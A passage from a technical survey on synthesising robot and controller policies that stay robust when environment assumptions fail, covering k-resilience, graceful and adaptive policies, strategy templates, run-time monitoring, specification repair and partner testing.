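- **Cooperate:** where possible, let the other agents satisfy the assumptions, or help them to.

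Plain implication achieves only the first aim. In 2014, Bloem and colleagues found no method that achieved all four.

### Tolerating a few violations

A designer can rarely delete an assumption outright, because the policy usually needs it to meet its guarantees, but a policy can often survive a few violations. Ehlers and Topcu showed how to synthesise k-resilient policies for GR(1) specifications. According to Bloem and colleagues, such a policy meets its guarantees as long as at most k violations occur between violation-free periods that are long enough for it to recover. K-resilience applies to assumptions about individual moves, such as "the robot ends up in the cell it steers towards", because no single step can violate an "always eventually" assumption.

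*DCSYNTH* (2017), a paper on a synthesis tool, makes this precise by defining a recovery period as at least b consecutive steps without a violation. It replaces the original assumption with a weaker one and then synthesises as usual. The table compares four possible assumptions for k = 1 and b = 3, and shows whether the guarantee must hold at step 9 in each of two runs:

| The guarantee must hold if | Violations at steps 4 and 7 | Violations at steps 4 and 5 |
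|---|---|---|
| The original assumption has held at every step so far | No | No |
| The original assumption holds now | Yes | Yes |
| At most one violation has occurred since the last recovery period | No | Yes |
| No three consecutive steps so far contained more than one violation | Yes | No |

If violations are counted only from the last recovery period, the policy's guarantee resumes after a burst once three steps pass without a violation, but it doesn't cover violations that recur every third step. Limiting the number of violations in any three consecutive steps covers that pattern indefinitely, but a single burst ends the guarantee permanently. The designer therefore needs to know whether violations tend to come in bursts or at regular intervals.

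A solver can also compute how many violations a policy can tolerate. In an example from *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014), a robot must visit a goal region whenever it receives a signal and must never hit an obstacle, on the assumption that it always moves as requested. The analysis found that the robot could tolerate five faulty moves, although only one was expected because the goal is one cell away from the obstacle. The specification was missing a guarantee, and adding it reduced the number to one. An unexpectedly high tolerance can therefore indicate that the specification requires too little.

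*Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) looks for policies that withstand as many unmodelled disturbances as possible. It finds that withstanding more disturbances can mean worse long-run behaviour.

A k-resilient policy is correct, but it may still shut down like an ordinary policy after k + 1 violations without a recovery period. If there are several assumptions, tolerating more violations of one may mean tolerating fewer of another. Ehlers and Topcu's method gives the designer all the best combinations to choose from.

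### Recovering after the last violation

The designer can require that finitely many violations cause only finitely many failures, instead of fixing a number. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) adds this requirement to RATSY, a tool for GR(1) synthesis. Its example is an arbiter that must grant each of two clients' requests in the next step but never grant both at once. The arbiter is synthesised under the assumption that the clients never make requests simultaneously. In one correct solution, a single simultaneous request sends the arbiter into a state where it never grants anything again. A robust arbiter drops one of the two requests, grants the other, and continues as normal.

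To rule out the first solution, RATSY adds the missing transitions to the game, so that either side can break its rules. Two variables, ok_e and ok_s, become false whenever the environment or the system does so. The policy must then satisfy the original GR(1) condition and also

GF ¬ok_s → GF ¬ok_e

The system can fail infinitely often only if the environment violates the assumptions about it infinitely often. Any violation could be the last, so the policy has to work towards recovery after each one.

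The cost rises steeply with the number of clients:

| Clients | Ordinary synthesis, seconds | Robust synthesis, seconds | Ordinary circuit, lines of code | Robust circuit, lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 85 | 501 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 11.13 | 324 | 5,614 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 3,485 | 1,072 | 90,215 |
| 15 | 3.30 | 26,172 | 2,215 | 6.2 million |

With 15 clients, robust synthesis takes over seven hours and produces a circuit that nobody could review by hand.

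"Finitely many" also sets no upper limit, so a policy that fails a million times after one violation satisfies the condition. In simulations, though, the arbiters usually recovered after at most one failure. If new violations keep arriving before the policy has recovered, it may never meet its guarantees again. RATSY's condition also covers only rules about individual moves, so the robot still doesn't have to visit the rooms if a door stays shut forever.

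### Losses in proportion to the violation

Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider's robust linear temporal logic distinguishes more degrees of violation. A formula has one of five truth values, of which 1111 means true and the other four are increasingly false. For "always p", the four digits record whether G p, FG p, GF p and F p are true, where FG p means that p is true at every step from some point onwards. An implication is fully true if its second part has at least the same value as its first. For "always p implies always q", this gives:

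| Value of "always p" | When p is true | What the implication requires of q |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | At every step | True at every step |
| 0111 | At all but finitely many steps | True at all but finitely many steps |
| 0011 | Infinitely often, but also false infinitely often | True infinitely often |
| 0001 | At least once, but only finitely often | True at least once |
| 0000 | Never | Nothing |

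Suppose p means that the other robot is out of the corridor and q means that the delivery robot is on schedule. If the other robot blocks the corridor a few times and then stays out, both the robust logic and RATSY's condition allow the delivery robot to fall behind but require it to eventually be on schedule for good. If the other robot comes and goes forever, RATSY's condition requires nothing, but the robust logic requires the delivery robot to be on schedule infinitely often.

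The scale is coarse, since one blockage and a million blockages both have the value 0111. Vacuous satisfaction also returns in the last row, where a policy that prevents p from ever becoming true has no obligations left. This logic therefore doesn't make a policy cooperate.

A solver can look for a policy that guarantees the highest possible value. *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann, 2022) points out that such a policy need not do better when the environment makes a mistake. If the guaranteed value is 0011 and a mistake makes 0111 achievable, the policy may still achieve only 0011. The paper instead synthesises adaptive policies, which secure the highest value still achievable after every history. A strongly adaptive policy also gives the environment as many opportunities as possible to make such mistakes, but some games have no such policy. Computing either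 type takes doubly exponential time, as ordinary LTL synthesis does.

Adaptive policies partly meet the goal of never giving up, because they exploit environment behaviour that is better than the worst case. Best-effort policies, introduced earlier for partners with their own specifications, serve the same goal when success isn't certain. Suppose a robot must infinitely often signal to its partner and see the partner yield in the next step. No policy can guarantee this, so ordinary synthesis reports that the specification is unrealisable and returns no policy. But the robot may still succeed if it keeps signalling, which it can't do if it never signals. Bloem and colleagues note that for a single system, finding a best-effort policy takes no longer in the worst case than ordinary synthesis. They also mention a fallback in which the controller warns a human operator several steps before it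 might fail.

### Policies that don't block the others

None of these methods stops a policy from causing the violation. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze of three columns and two rows. The robot with the synthesised policy must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, and the other robot is assumed to keep visiting the remaining two. Walls force both to pass through the middle column. The obvious solution is to wait for the other robot to pass and then go.

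The widely used GR(1) solver slugs found a different policy. The synthesised robot waits until the other robot has moved up, then drives to the lower left corner and stays there for ever. The other robot can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption is false and the synthesised robot never has to visit its own goals again. If the other robot hesitates at the start, the synthesised robot parks in the middle column instead.

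Aminof and colleagues would reject the assumption about the other robot, because that robot can't enforce it alone. But without this assumption, the synthesised robot can't guarantee its own visits. Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumption but require that, after every finite history that the policy allows, the other robot still has some way to satisfy all its "always eventually" assumptions. Researchers call such a policy graceful.

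A designer can't add this property to the formula, because it concerns what could still happen, and a formula in linear temporal logic describes only what happens in a single run. Majumdar and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm. Its worst-case running time still grows with the square of the number of states, as in ordinary GR(1) synthesis.

In *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015) developed a similar method for a robot that patrols between two places and shares the floor with a moving obstacle, which may be a person. The specification assumes that the obstacle eventually moves away if the robot stays next to it for a long time. Under the ordinary policy, the robot often drives towards the obstacle and traps it in a corner, where it can't move away.

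Their method changes the solution in three ways:

1. It removes every move by the robot that would leave the obstacle without a legal move.
2. While the robot is waiting, there must always be some way for it to make progress towards its goal without leaving the waiting area first.
3. From every winning position, there must be a path to each of the other agent's goals.

The resulting policy pursues each of its own goals in turn, then the other agent's goals. If the other agent doesn't take the opportunity, the policy moves on, so it may still corner the obstacle for a while, but not forever.

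On a 15×8 grid, checking that a policy exists took 0.7 seconds with ordinary synthesis and 1.2 seconds with the cooperative method. On a 32×32 maze with a door, which has about two million positions, the check took 24.5 and 454.5 seconds. The cooperative method can therefore be much slower in practice, even though its worst-case complexity is the same. In some games no cooperative policy exists, for example if the other agent can reach a position where it has no legal move. Ehlers and colleagues suggest starting with an ordinary policy in such games and switching to a cooperative one if the game reaches a position that has one.

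Even under a graceful policy, the synthesised robot may stop pursuing its goal if the other robot violates the assumption on its own, for example by breaking down in the middle column. Krishna and colleagues note that the obvious way to combine gracefulness with robustness takes doubly exponential time in the number of assumptions and guarantees, so they instead choose among precomputed policies at run time. The next section covers this approach and the repair of specifications, as in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026).

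### Keeping many policies instead of one

Sometimes the robot itself loses an action, for instance when a corridor closes or a motor fails. A single policy may depend on that action in many states, and the robot may not have time to wait for the solver to compute a new policy.

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, therefore compute a strategy template, which describes infinitely many winning policies at once. It places three kinds of restriction on the robot's moves:

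- The robot must never make a forbidden move. These are the moves that lead out of the set of winning states.
- It may make certain other moves only finitely often.
- Some moves form groups. If the robot keeps returning to a state where a group offers a move, it must keep making moves from that group.

Suppose a robot at a junction can drive to charger A, charger B or the lobby, returns to the junction after each trip, and must charge infinitely often. The template puts the moves to A and B in one group, so the robot can use A every time, alternate between the chargers, or visit the lobby a hundred times between charges.

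To obtain a policy, the robot ignores moves that are forbidden or allowed only finitely often and cycles through the rest. This works if every state has a move left, and if every state where a group offers a move still has one from that group. If the way to A closes, the robot marks that move as forbidden and checks both conditions again. The move to B remains, so the robot can carry on without solving the game again. If the way to B closes as well, the group has no usable move left, and the solver has to search the smaller map for a new solution, which it will find if one exists.

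The check takes time proportional to the number of moves. Computing the template has the same worst-case running time as a standard algorithm that produces only one policy. The robot can keep using an unreliable action whenever it is available, provided each state has a reliable alternative that the template allows without limit.

Anand and colleagues tested this on more than 200 games from the reactive-synthesis competition by disabling randomly chosen moves. Most games never needed a new solution, even with 30% of the moves disabled, and the conflicts affected very few states. But real faults are less evenly spread. A broken gripper removes the same action in every state, which is more likely to empty a group than disabling the same number of moves at random.

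Templates also help when the designer adds a new goal, because the solver can compute a template for that goal alone and combine it with the old one. When goals were added one at a time on more than 1,400 games, the template tool took 91 milliseconds on average, compared with 208 for an established solver that starts again each time. When all the goals were available from the start, the established solver averaged 47 milliseconds and the template tool 60, though the template tool was faster on 93% of the games.

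Combining templates can miss solutions because a template doesn't include every winning policy. In one example, a player's first goal requires it to eventually stop visiting a certain state, and its second goal can be met either by visiting that state forever or by staying put. The template for the second goal allows only the visits, so the combined template fails even though staying put would satisfy both goals. No such case occurred in the benchmarks.

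A template protects an agent against losing its own actions, but not against a partner making a move that isn't in the model. To handle such moves, the designer still needs one of the methods that tolerate violated assumptions.

### Templates with probabilities

*Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) extends templates to games with random outcomes. It replaces each random state with a small set of states controlled by the two players, which turns the problem into a game without chance. The templates cover only policies that win with probability 1, and the paper doesn't implement the method.

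For a lower probability such as 0.75, restricting moves one at a time isn't enough, because two risks may each be acceptable but not both together. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a certificate, which assigns each state an upper limit, between 0 and 1, on the probability that the robot will ever leave the region where it can still succeed. At each step, the robot may choose any mixture of actions that doesn't raise the expected value of this limit. It must also follow a template that ensures progress within the region.

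In the paper's example, a robot starts at one of two locations with equal probability and has to reach a factory. From each location, it can take a safe path or a risky one that leaves it stuck forever with probability 0.5. Once at the factory, it must maintain the machines infinitely often and may enter a radiation area only finitely often. The template covers these two requirements. The overall probability of success must be at least 0.75.

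One certificate gives both starting locations the value 0.25, the factory 0 and the state of being stuck 1. If the robot takes the risky path with probability p, the expected value after the journey is 0.5p, so the condition is

0.25 ≥ 0.5p

The robot may therefore choose the risky path with probability up to 0.5. It can check this condition at its current location without considering what it would have done at the other location.

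The designer has to decide in advance how to divide the permitted risk. A certificate with the values 0.5 and 0 for the two locations has the same average as one that divides the risk equally, so it also guarantees success with probability 0.75. It lets the robot always take the risky path from the first location but never from the second. If the safe path from the first location is then blocked, the robot can keep its guarantee under this certificate but not under the equal one.

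To compute a certificate, Baier and colleagues start from a single policy that achieves the required probability. They identify the states from which it can still succeed, and use linear programming to find the certificate that leaves the robot as much freedom as possible. They then compute the template for the remaining game. On models with up to 34,645 states, this took up to about a minute, excluding the time to find the initial policy.

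They also tested the method in a simulation where a robot has to cross a grid, where it can get stuck in puddles, and then maintain a machine. The model didn't include mechanical wear. At each step, simulated sensors assigned a random amount of wear to each possible move. The initial policy guaranteed success with probability about 0.86. By choosing the move with the least wear among those the certificate allowed, the robot reduced wear by 40% without lowering this guarantee. Accepting a lower probability of success reduced wear further.

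The guarantee still depends on the probabilities in the model. If the risky path to the factory leaves the robot stuck with probability 0.7, a robot that takes it half the time succeeds with probability 0.65. The robot can restore the guarantee of 0.75 without a new solution by lowering p, the probability that it takes the risky path, to about 0.36, because the condition becomes 0.25 ≥ 0.7p. But somebody first has to notice that the probability in the model is wrong.

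## Detecting a change at run time and adapting

A robot can also adapt while it works by repeatedly recording what happens, deciding whether an assumption has failed, and changing its policy if one has. Each step takes time, and until all three are complete the robot follows a policy whose proof may no longer apply.

### What a record can show

An assumption about individual moves, such as "the bus is never locked", is a safety property. It fails at a particular step, so a program that checks every step can report the failure at once. An assumption that something always eventually happens, such as a door opening, is a liveness property. It sets no deadline, so no finite record can refute it. A finite record can't confirm it either, because a door that has opened every day so far may still jam.

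Assumed probabilities fall in between, because a record can make them implausible. Suppose the delivery robot reviews its corridor meetings in blocks of 20 and raises an alarm if a block contains at least four refusals. A partner that yields with probability 0.95 triggers the alarm in 1.6% of blocks, and one that yields with probability 0.70 triggers it in 89%. If the second partner replaces the first at the start of a block, the robot detects the change after about 22 meetings on average. By then it has lost four or five more parcels than it would have on the detour. Lowering the threshold to three refusals raises the detection rate to 96% per block, but also raises the false alarm rate to 7.5%.

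The robot shouldn't estimate the new probability from the block that triggered the alarm. A block triggers the alarm only if it contains at least four refusals, so even a false alarm makes the other robot look unreliable. Once the robot adapts by taking the detour, it no longer meets the other robot and can't find out whether somebody has replaced that robot with a better one. To find out, it has to try the corridor now and then, and it risks losing a parcel each time.

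### One policy for each subset of assumptions

Krishna and colleagues address the hardest case, assumptions of the form "always eventually". Their method computes a separate policy for each subset of assumptions that the partner might fulfil, and estimates at run time which subset the partner is fulfilling.

A game of matching pennies illustrates this. In each round, the player with the synthesised policy shows heads or tails. The partner sees this and either shows a side of its own coin or sits the round out. The specification assumes that the partner shows each side infinitely often, and it requires infinitely many matches on heads and infinitely many on tails.

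Any winning policy must in the long run be patient, showing heads until the partner shows heads, then tails until the partner shows tails, and so on. If the partner only ever shows tails, the patient policy shows heads forever and never gets a match. It still satisfies the specification, because one assumption is false. A player who knew the partner's habit would show tails every time and get infinitely many matches.

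The library for this game has four policies: the patient one, "always heads", "always tails", and one for a partner that eventually shows neither side. With ten assumptions, a library needs 1,024 policies. Each policy must be graceful, meaning the partner can always still fulfil every assumption, and it must stay in the region from which a graceful policy can win under the original specification. Of the policies that meet these conditions, the library stores one that fulfils the most guarantees. All guarantees count equally, so a policy that visits two storerooms is chosen over one that visits a single kitchen.

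To build the library, the solver goes through the subsets of guarantees from largest to smallest. For each one, it tries the subsets of assumptions from smallest to largest and solves a game for every pair. For each state and each subset of assumptions, it keeps the first policy that works. Ten assumptions and ten guarantees would require about a million games. In the worst case, this still takes exponentially less computation than synthesising one graceful policy that responds as well as possible to every combination of failures.

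### Estimating which assumptions will last

Since no record can settle a liveness assumption, Krishna and colleagues give each one a score w between 0 and 1. The score starts at 1, and a second number α sets how fast it decays. At every step, the monitor does one of two things:

- If the assumption's condition is true now, it sets w to 1 and multiplies α by a constant λ below 1.
- Otherwise, it multiplies w by 1 − α.

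Each occurrence therefore makes the score decay more slowly afterwards. For a door that opens every fifth step, with α starting at 0.5 and λ = 0.9 (the values in the paper's experiments), the score falls to 0.09 between the first and second openings. After the tenth opening it falls only to 0.46, and after the thirtieth only to 0.92. If the gaps between openings have an upper limit, the score converges to 1, and the monitor doesn't need to be given that limit. If the door stops opening, the score converges to 0.

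This slow response becomes a problem if a door jams after long use. The score takes 33 steps to fall below one half after 30 openings, but about 52,000 after 100 openings. The method therefore works much better for a door that was already stuck when the robot arrived than for one that fails after a year. Restarting the monitors now and then would speed up detection, but the convergence proof relies on α continuing to shrink.

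The next step is to turn the scores into a probability for each policy in the library. For a non-empty subset B of the assumptions, the method computes

s(B) = (lowest w in B) − max(highest w outside B, γ), where γ = 1/ln(3 + t)

The variable t is the number of steps so far. The value s(B) is high if every assumption in B seems to hold and all the others seem to have failed. A separate monitor, which tracks whether any assumption still recurs, provides the value for the empty subset. Each subset gets the weight (1 + s)/(1 − s), and its probability is its share of the total weight.

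Suppose that at step 100 of matching pennies, tails has a score of 0.95 and heads 0.10. "Always tails" then has a probability of about 0.88 and the patient policy about 0.11. The player draws a policy with these probabilities, uses it for one move, updates the scores and draws again.

A player could avoid random draws by alternating between heads and tails in longer and longer phases. Eventually the phases would outlast any gap in the partner's play, so matches would recur for ever. But the useful phases would also get further apart.

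### What the convergence theorem promises

The method works if the partner is non-adversarial, which Krishna and colleagues define by two conditions:

- The partner fulfils the same subset of assumptions whatever policy it meets, provided that policy is graceful.
- Against any fixed policy, the gaps between occurrences of each fulfilled assumption have an upper limit. The limit may depend on the policy, and the player doesn't need to know it.

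They prove that, under these conditions, the probability of using the right policy converges to 1 in almost every run. The proof must handle a circular dependence, since the policy affects the partner's moves, which affect the scores, which determine the next policy. It uses a lower bound on the probability that the player uses one policy from the library for N steps in a row. With two assumptions and N = 5, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁷ around step 100. The bound is enough to prove that such N-step stretches keep occurring, but it gives no useful estimate of how soon they occur.

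While the player is still learning, every policy in the library keeps the play in the winning region. An early mistake therefore can't make the original specification impossible to satisfy, but it can rule out better results. For example, if the robot drives down a one-way ramp before the scores have settled, it may permanently lose access to some rooms, and the theorem guarantees only the best result among the rooms it can still reach. There is also no deadline for any visit.

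Krishna and colleagues built a tool called Grace and compared it with a baseline that computes a single robust and graceful policy. The table shows five of their twelve benchmarks, with the number of assumptions and guarantees in brackets. The last column gives the average step after which the probability of using the right policy stayed above 0.99.

| Benchmark | Grace, seconds | Baseline, seconds | Steps to settle |
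|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies (2, 2) | 6.55 | 1.36 | 193 |
| Lift (2, 2) | 6.28 | 2.41 | 97 |
| Lift (3, 3) | 274.66 | 390.32 | 198 |
| Scheduler (2, 2) | 7.02 | 13.37 | 124 |
| Scheduler (3, 3) | 2,786.50 | Over 3,600 | 274 |

Grace was faster on eight of the twelve, and its advantage grew with the size of the problem. But all the games were small, with at most 54 states and three assumptions, and the largest scheduler still took 46 minutes. This tool is far from being able to build a library for ten assumptions.

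The published formula can't produce the step counts in the last column. With two assumptions, even if every monitor is correct, γ keeps the probability of the right policy to at most 0.93 at step 193, and that probability would take more than 10²⁰ steps to reach 0.99. The tool presumably uses a much smaller γ. A designer who implements the formula as printed can expect the robot to keep choosing a wrong policy in several per cent of its moves.

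### When the partner adapts too

In the Grace experiments, the simulated partner behaves arbitrarily for a while and then permanently fulfils a fixed subset of the assumptions. It meets the definition of non-adversarial by construction, so the experiments don't test whether real partners meet it.

Krishna and colleagues describe a partner that fulfils different assumptions depending on how the player acts. In matching pennies, this partner always shows the opposite of the player's side. If the player keeps showing heads, the partner shows tails for ever and fulfils only one of the two assumptions. If the player keeps switching, the partner shows both sides infinitely often and fulfils both.

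Against this partner, the adaptive policy does worse than the patient one. While the player mostly shows heads, the monitors record tails, so "always tails" becomes more likely. When the player switches to tails, the partner answers with heads and the scores reverse. The partner keeps showing both sides, so both assumptions are true, but there is never a match. The adaptive policy therefore violates the original specification. The patient policy would also never match, but it would satisfy the specification because one assumption would be false.

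The condition can also fail when the other agent isn't hostile. Suppose another robot yields only after three requests in a row. It always eventually yields to a delivery robot that keeps asking, but never to one that asks once and leaves. If the monitors wrongly report that it doesn't yield, and the delivery robot switches to asking once, the other robot will never yield and the report will seem correct.

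A designer can check for this before deployment by running each policy in the library against the real partner for a long, uninterrupted period. If different assumptions recur under different policies, the partner's choice depends on the policy and the theorem doesn't apply. The random mixture is a poor test because it switches too often to show how the partner responds to any one policy. A partner that learns over several weeks may pass even the longer test and then change its behaviour.

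### Repairing the specification

If the partner makes a move that the model rules out, no policy in the library has a response, so the designer has to change the specification.

*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* uses a bus arbiter as its main example. As in Finkbeiner's example, the arbiter must eventually grant every request from two devices, but never grant requests from both at once. It must also deny access while the bus is locked. In the paper's example, somebody locks the bus, which violates the specification's assumption that it is never locked.

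Deleting the assumption makes the specification unrealisable without also dropping one guarantee, because the bus could stay locked for ever while requests are waiting. An earlier repair method by Buckworth and colleagues removed the rule against granting access to a locked bus. If the designer instead weakens the assumption to "the bus is always eventually unlocked", the arbiter can keep all its guarantees by waiting until the bus is unlocked and then serving the devices in turn.

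The weaker assumption has two drawbacks that the list of guarantees doesn't show. A monitor could report a violation of "never locked" immediately, but it can never report that "always eventually unlocked" has failed. The arbiter could also have guaranteed to grant each request within a few steps under the original assumption, whereas now the wait depends on whoever controls the lock.

The repair method takes a specification and a record that violates it, and proceeds as follows:

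1. It finds the assumptions that the record violates.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens these assumptions until they allow the record. It can restrict when a rule applies, add another permitted outcome, or replace "now" with "eventually".
3. A GR(1) solver checks whether the guarantees are still realisable. If they are, the repair is complete.
4. If not, the solver produces an environment policy that defeats every system policy. The learner weakens the guarantees so that sample plays of this environment policy no longer violate them, and the method returns to step 3.

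After exploring many possible repairs, the search selects the one with stronger guarantees when two have the same assumptions, and the one with stronger assumptions when two have the same guarantees. When each repair keeps a guarantee that the other gives up, they can't be ranked by logic alone, so a person has to choose.

Preferring stronger assumptions is unusual, since a policy that needs weaker ones works in more environments. The argument for it is that one record gives little information about how the environment has changed, so weakening the assumptions a lot may weaken them in the wrong direction. If a second record then violates the new assumptions, the designer has to weaken them again to allow both records, and the result may be too weak to support the guarantees.

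But caution also has a drawback in the arbiter example. The final repair keeps a second assumption, that the bus is locked only while no device is requesting or using it. The record contained a single step in which this happened to be true. The first time somebody locks the bus during a request, this assumption fails and the arbiter needs another repair, even though assuming the bus is "always eventually unlocked" would have been enough on its own.

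### Results on five case studies

*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* compares this search with a simpler method that can only delete assumptions and guarantees. In all five case studies, the search found a repair that its criteria prefer:

| Case study | Specifications explored | Guarantees after deleting | Guarantees after weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 21 | All kept | All kept |
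| Traffic light, two roads | 21 | All kept | All kept |
| Traffic light, one road | 12 | One lost | All kept |
| Bus arbiter | 831 | One lost | All kept |
| Mine pump | 4,571 | One lost | All kept, as reported |

The result for the mine pump is doubtful. A controller must run the pump in the step after high water and switch it off in the step after methane appears, because pumping in methane could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together, but they do in the record.

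The repaired specification in the paper's appendix weakens the methane rule by letting the pump run after methane if methane and high water are both present at that moment. It also assumes that methane and high water never occur together while the pump is on.

Suppose high water and methane both appear and the controller leaves the pump off. In the next step, the controller must pump because of the high water. If the methane or the water has cleared by then, the methane rule also requires it to keep the pump off. To avoid this contradiction, the controller has to switch the pump on as soon as both appear. That makes the new assumption false and releases the controller from all its obligations. The specification is realisable only because the controller can itself violate the assumption by pumping while methane is present.

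A better repair would be to run the pump after high water unless there is methane. The paper discusses this repair as an illustration, but the search returned the other one. Before using an automatic repair, a designer should therefore run the new policy on the record that triggered the repair. Here, that test would have shown the pump starting while methane was present.

The search explores so many candidates that it is too slow to run during operation, so the designer has to guess which violations are likely and compute the repairs in advance.

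### Repair while a learning agent is running

A faster repair procedure that returns a single solution can run while the system is operating. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) combines such a procedure with an agent that learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. A shield synthesised from a GR(1) specification checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that the specification forbids. When a monitor detects a violated assumption, the system pauses the agent, repairs the specification and synthesises a new shield.

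The repair was tested on a mine pump with varying electricity prices. The agents trained in a mine where high water and methane never occurred together, and were then evaluated in one where both could occur at once. Here the repair did produce the safer rule, which is to pump after high water unless there is methane.

| Controller | Average reward after the change | Runs that met the repaired guarantees |
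|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent, fixed shield | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent, adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| Policy synthesised from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |

The adaptive shield replaced about a fifth of the agent's actions. The controllers in the last two rows met the repaired guarantees, but the learning agent did so at a lower cost because it could choose when to pump. These percentages don't measure compliance with the original guarantees, which no controller can meet when high water and methane occur together.

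The second test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must never run out of oxygen. The specification assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the evaluation it fell by two from level 48 onwards. The repair dropped two of the goals for rescuing divers and kept the oxygen rule. With the adaptive shield, the submarine never ran out of oxygen and earned an average reward of 59, whereas with a fixed shield based on the wrong rate it always ran out. Two learning methods that penalise unsafe behaviour also kept the submarine safe but earned only about 20. The success rate covers only the oxygen rule, so it doesn't account for the dropped rescue goals.

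Pausing the agent is harmless if the world pauses too. In the mine model, water can rise by two units per step, so it can go from the danger threshold of 10 to the maximum of 18 in four steps. In one recorded repair, the submarine was at depth 35 with 48 units of oxygen. It rises four units per step, so it needed nine steps to surface. If the game had kept running, the repair could have taken at most 14 steps. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the agent can continue safely from the state in which it paused, but a real mine would have changed by the time the repair finished.

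Another requirement is that high water always eventually clears. This is realisable only if methane is absent for two consecutive steps infinitely often. The monitor can't detect a violation of this assumption about methane, so it issues a warning, without triggering a repair, if no such period has occurred for a long time.

### Patching, asking for help and reusing controllers

Often the specification is still right and only part of the model has changed. If the robot has a strategy template, the template may already contain another suitable move. Otherwise, the solver can patch the old policy by recomputing only the affected part.

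Suppose the solver has labelled each cell of a map with the number of steps within which the old policy is sure to reach the charger, and a pallet now blocks a cell labelled 6. A robot in a cell labelled 7 needs a route around the pallet to any cell labelled 6 or less, where the old policy can take over again. If the detour ended at a label of 7 or more, the robot could drive in circles forever. If there is no route to a lower label nearby, the solver tries a larger area, and in the worst case it has to solve the whole map.

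Patching reduces the work less when other agents matter. On a 100×100 grid with one other robot, there are 100 million combinations of positions. A patch of 25 cells still leaves 250,000, because the other robot could be anywhere on the grid.

The robot can also keep its policy and ask another agent to make the assumption true again, for instance a forklift that can remove the pallet. The forklift's designer can add "eventually remove the pallet" to the forklift's own guarantees and check whether they are still realisable together. If they aren't, the forklift should refuse, because helping would only move the failure to the forklift. Two robots that each wait for the other's help will wait for ever, so somebody also has to rule out circular requests. A deadline lets the delivery robot detect that the forklift has failed to help.

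A third possibility is to keep a collection of controllers, which a language model can write in advance for many situations. After a change, the robot updates its model, and a probabilistic model checker computes each controller's probability of success. The proof holds regardless of who or what wrote the controller. Checking is also usually much faster than synthesis, as in the city-crossing example of Carr and colleagues. But if every controller fails the check, a suitable policy may still exist outside the collection.

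The check is only as reliable as the updated model. Suppose that after an alarm in the corridor, the delivery robot records 20 new meetings and the other robot yields in 14. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of yielding is about [0.46, 0.88]. The whole interval is below 0.90, so the delivery robot can switch to a controller that takes the detour. If the other robot had yielded in 17 of the 20 meetings, the interval would include 0.90, and the delivery robot would need more data to tell which route is better.

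The three approaches make different promises during and after the change:

| Response | Guaranteed while the robot adapts | Guaranteed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the old policy | Progress as before, until the robot reaches the affected area | The original guarantee, in the corrected model |
| Ask for help | Only what the robot can ensure without the assumption | The original guarantee, if the assumption then stays true |
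| Reuse a checked controller | Only what a fallback policy ensures | The computed probability, in the updated model |

The robot therefore needs a fallback policy that stays safe without the failed assumption for as long as the adaptation takes. In the corridor, the detour can serve as the fallback because its success probability of 0.90 doesn't depend on the other robot. But this only helps a robot still at the entrance. A robot already inside when its partner stops yielding also needs a safe way to back out, which the designer has to include in the model before the robot sets off.

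## Testing a policy with partners and environments it was not built for

Although a proof covers combinations of behaviour that no tester would think to try, testing adds evidence about whether the real partner behaves as the model assumes.

A test plan needs four steps:

1. Collect partners from sources that had nothing to do with the policy or its model, such as another team's policies, hand-written rules and people.
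2. Run every policy with every partner and put the results in a table.
3. Replace the partner in the middle of a task.
4. Change one feature of the environment at a time, then several together, with both old and new partners.

Most of the recent evidence on these steps comes from agents that learned their policies by trial and error, policies written by language models, or language models acting as the agents. None of these policies were formally synthesised, so the results may not apply to policies that were.

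### What 300 runs without a failure show

If a policy fails with probability p on each independent run, it gets through 300 runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 0.05 when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

After 300 test runs without a failure, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 1%. For n failure-free runs, this limit is roughly 3/n. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%. Showing with the same confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.1% takes 2,995 failure-free runs.

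The limit applies only to the population of partners that the designer sampled, and only if each run uses a newly drawn partner. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 runs with each of ten partners. If 10% of the population always blocks the corridor, a sample of ten partners includes none of this type with probability 0.35. If no failures occur with the ten partners, the designer can conclude only that at most 26% of the population always causes a failure. If the population included no contractors' robots, the test gives no limit for them, however many runs it includes.

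*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages 100 episodes with each of five partners and computes the spread across those five averages instead of all 500 episodes, so that repeated runs with the same partner don't count as new evidence of how results vary between partners.

### A table of every policy with every partner

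Working with unfamiliar partners is called ad hoc teamwork. A related problem, zero-shot coordination, is to train agents separately so that they work together the first time they are paired. The usual test compares how well a policy works with copies of itself (self-play) and with policies from other training runs (cross-play).

Take again the two robots that can pass only by both keeping left or both keeping right, and suppose that they back up and retry when blocked. The table shows when four possible policies get past each other:

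| | Keeps left | Keeps right | Starts left, switches if blocked | Starts right, switches if blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps left | First try | Never | First try | Second try |
| Keeps right | Never | First try | Second try | First try |
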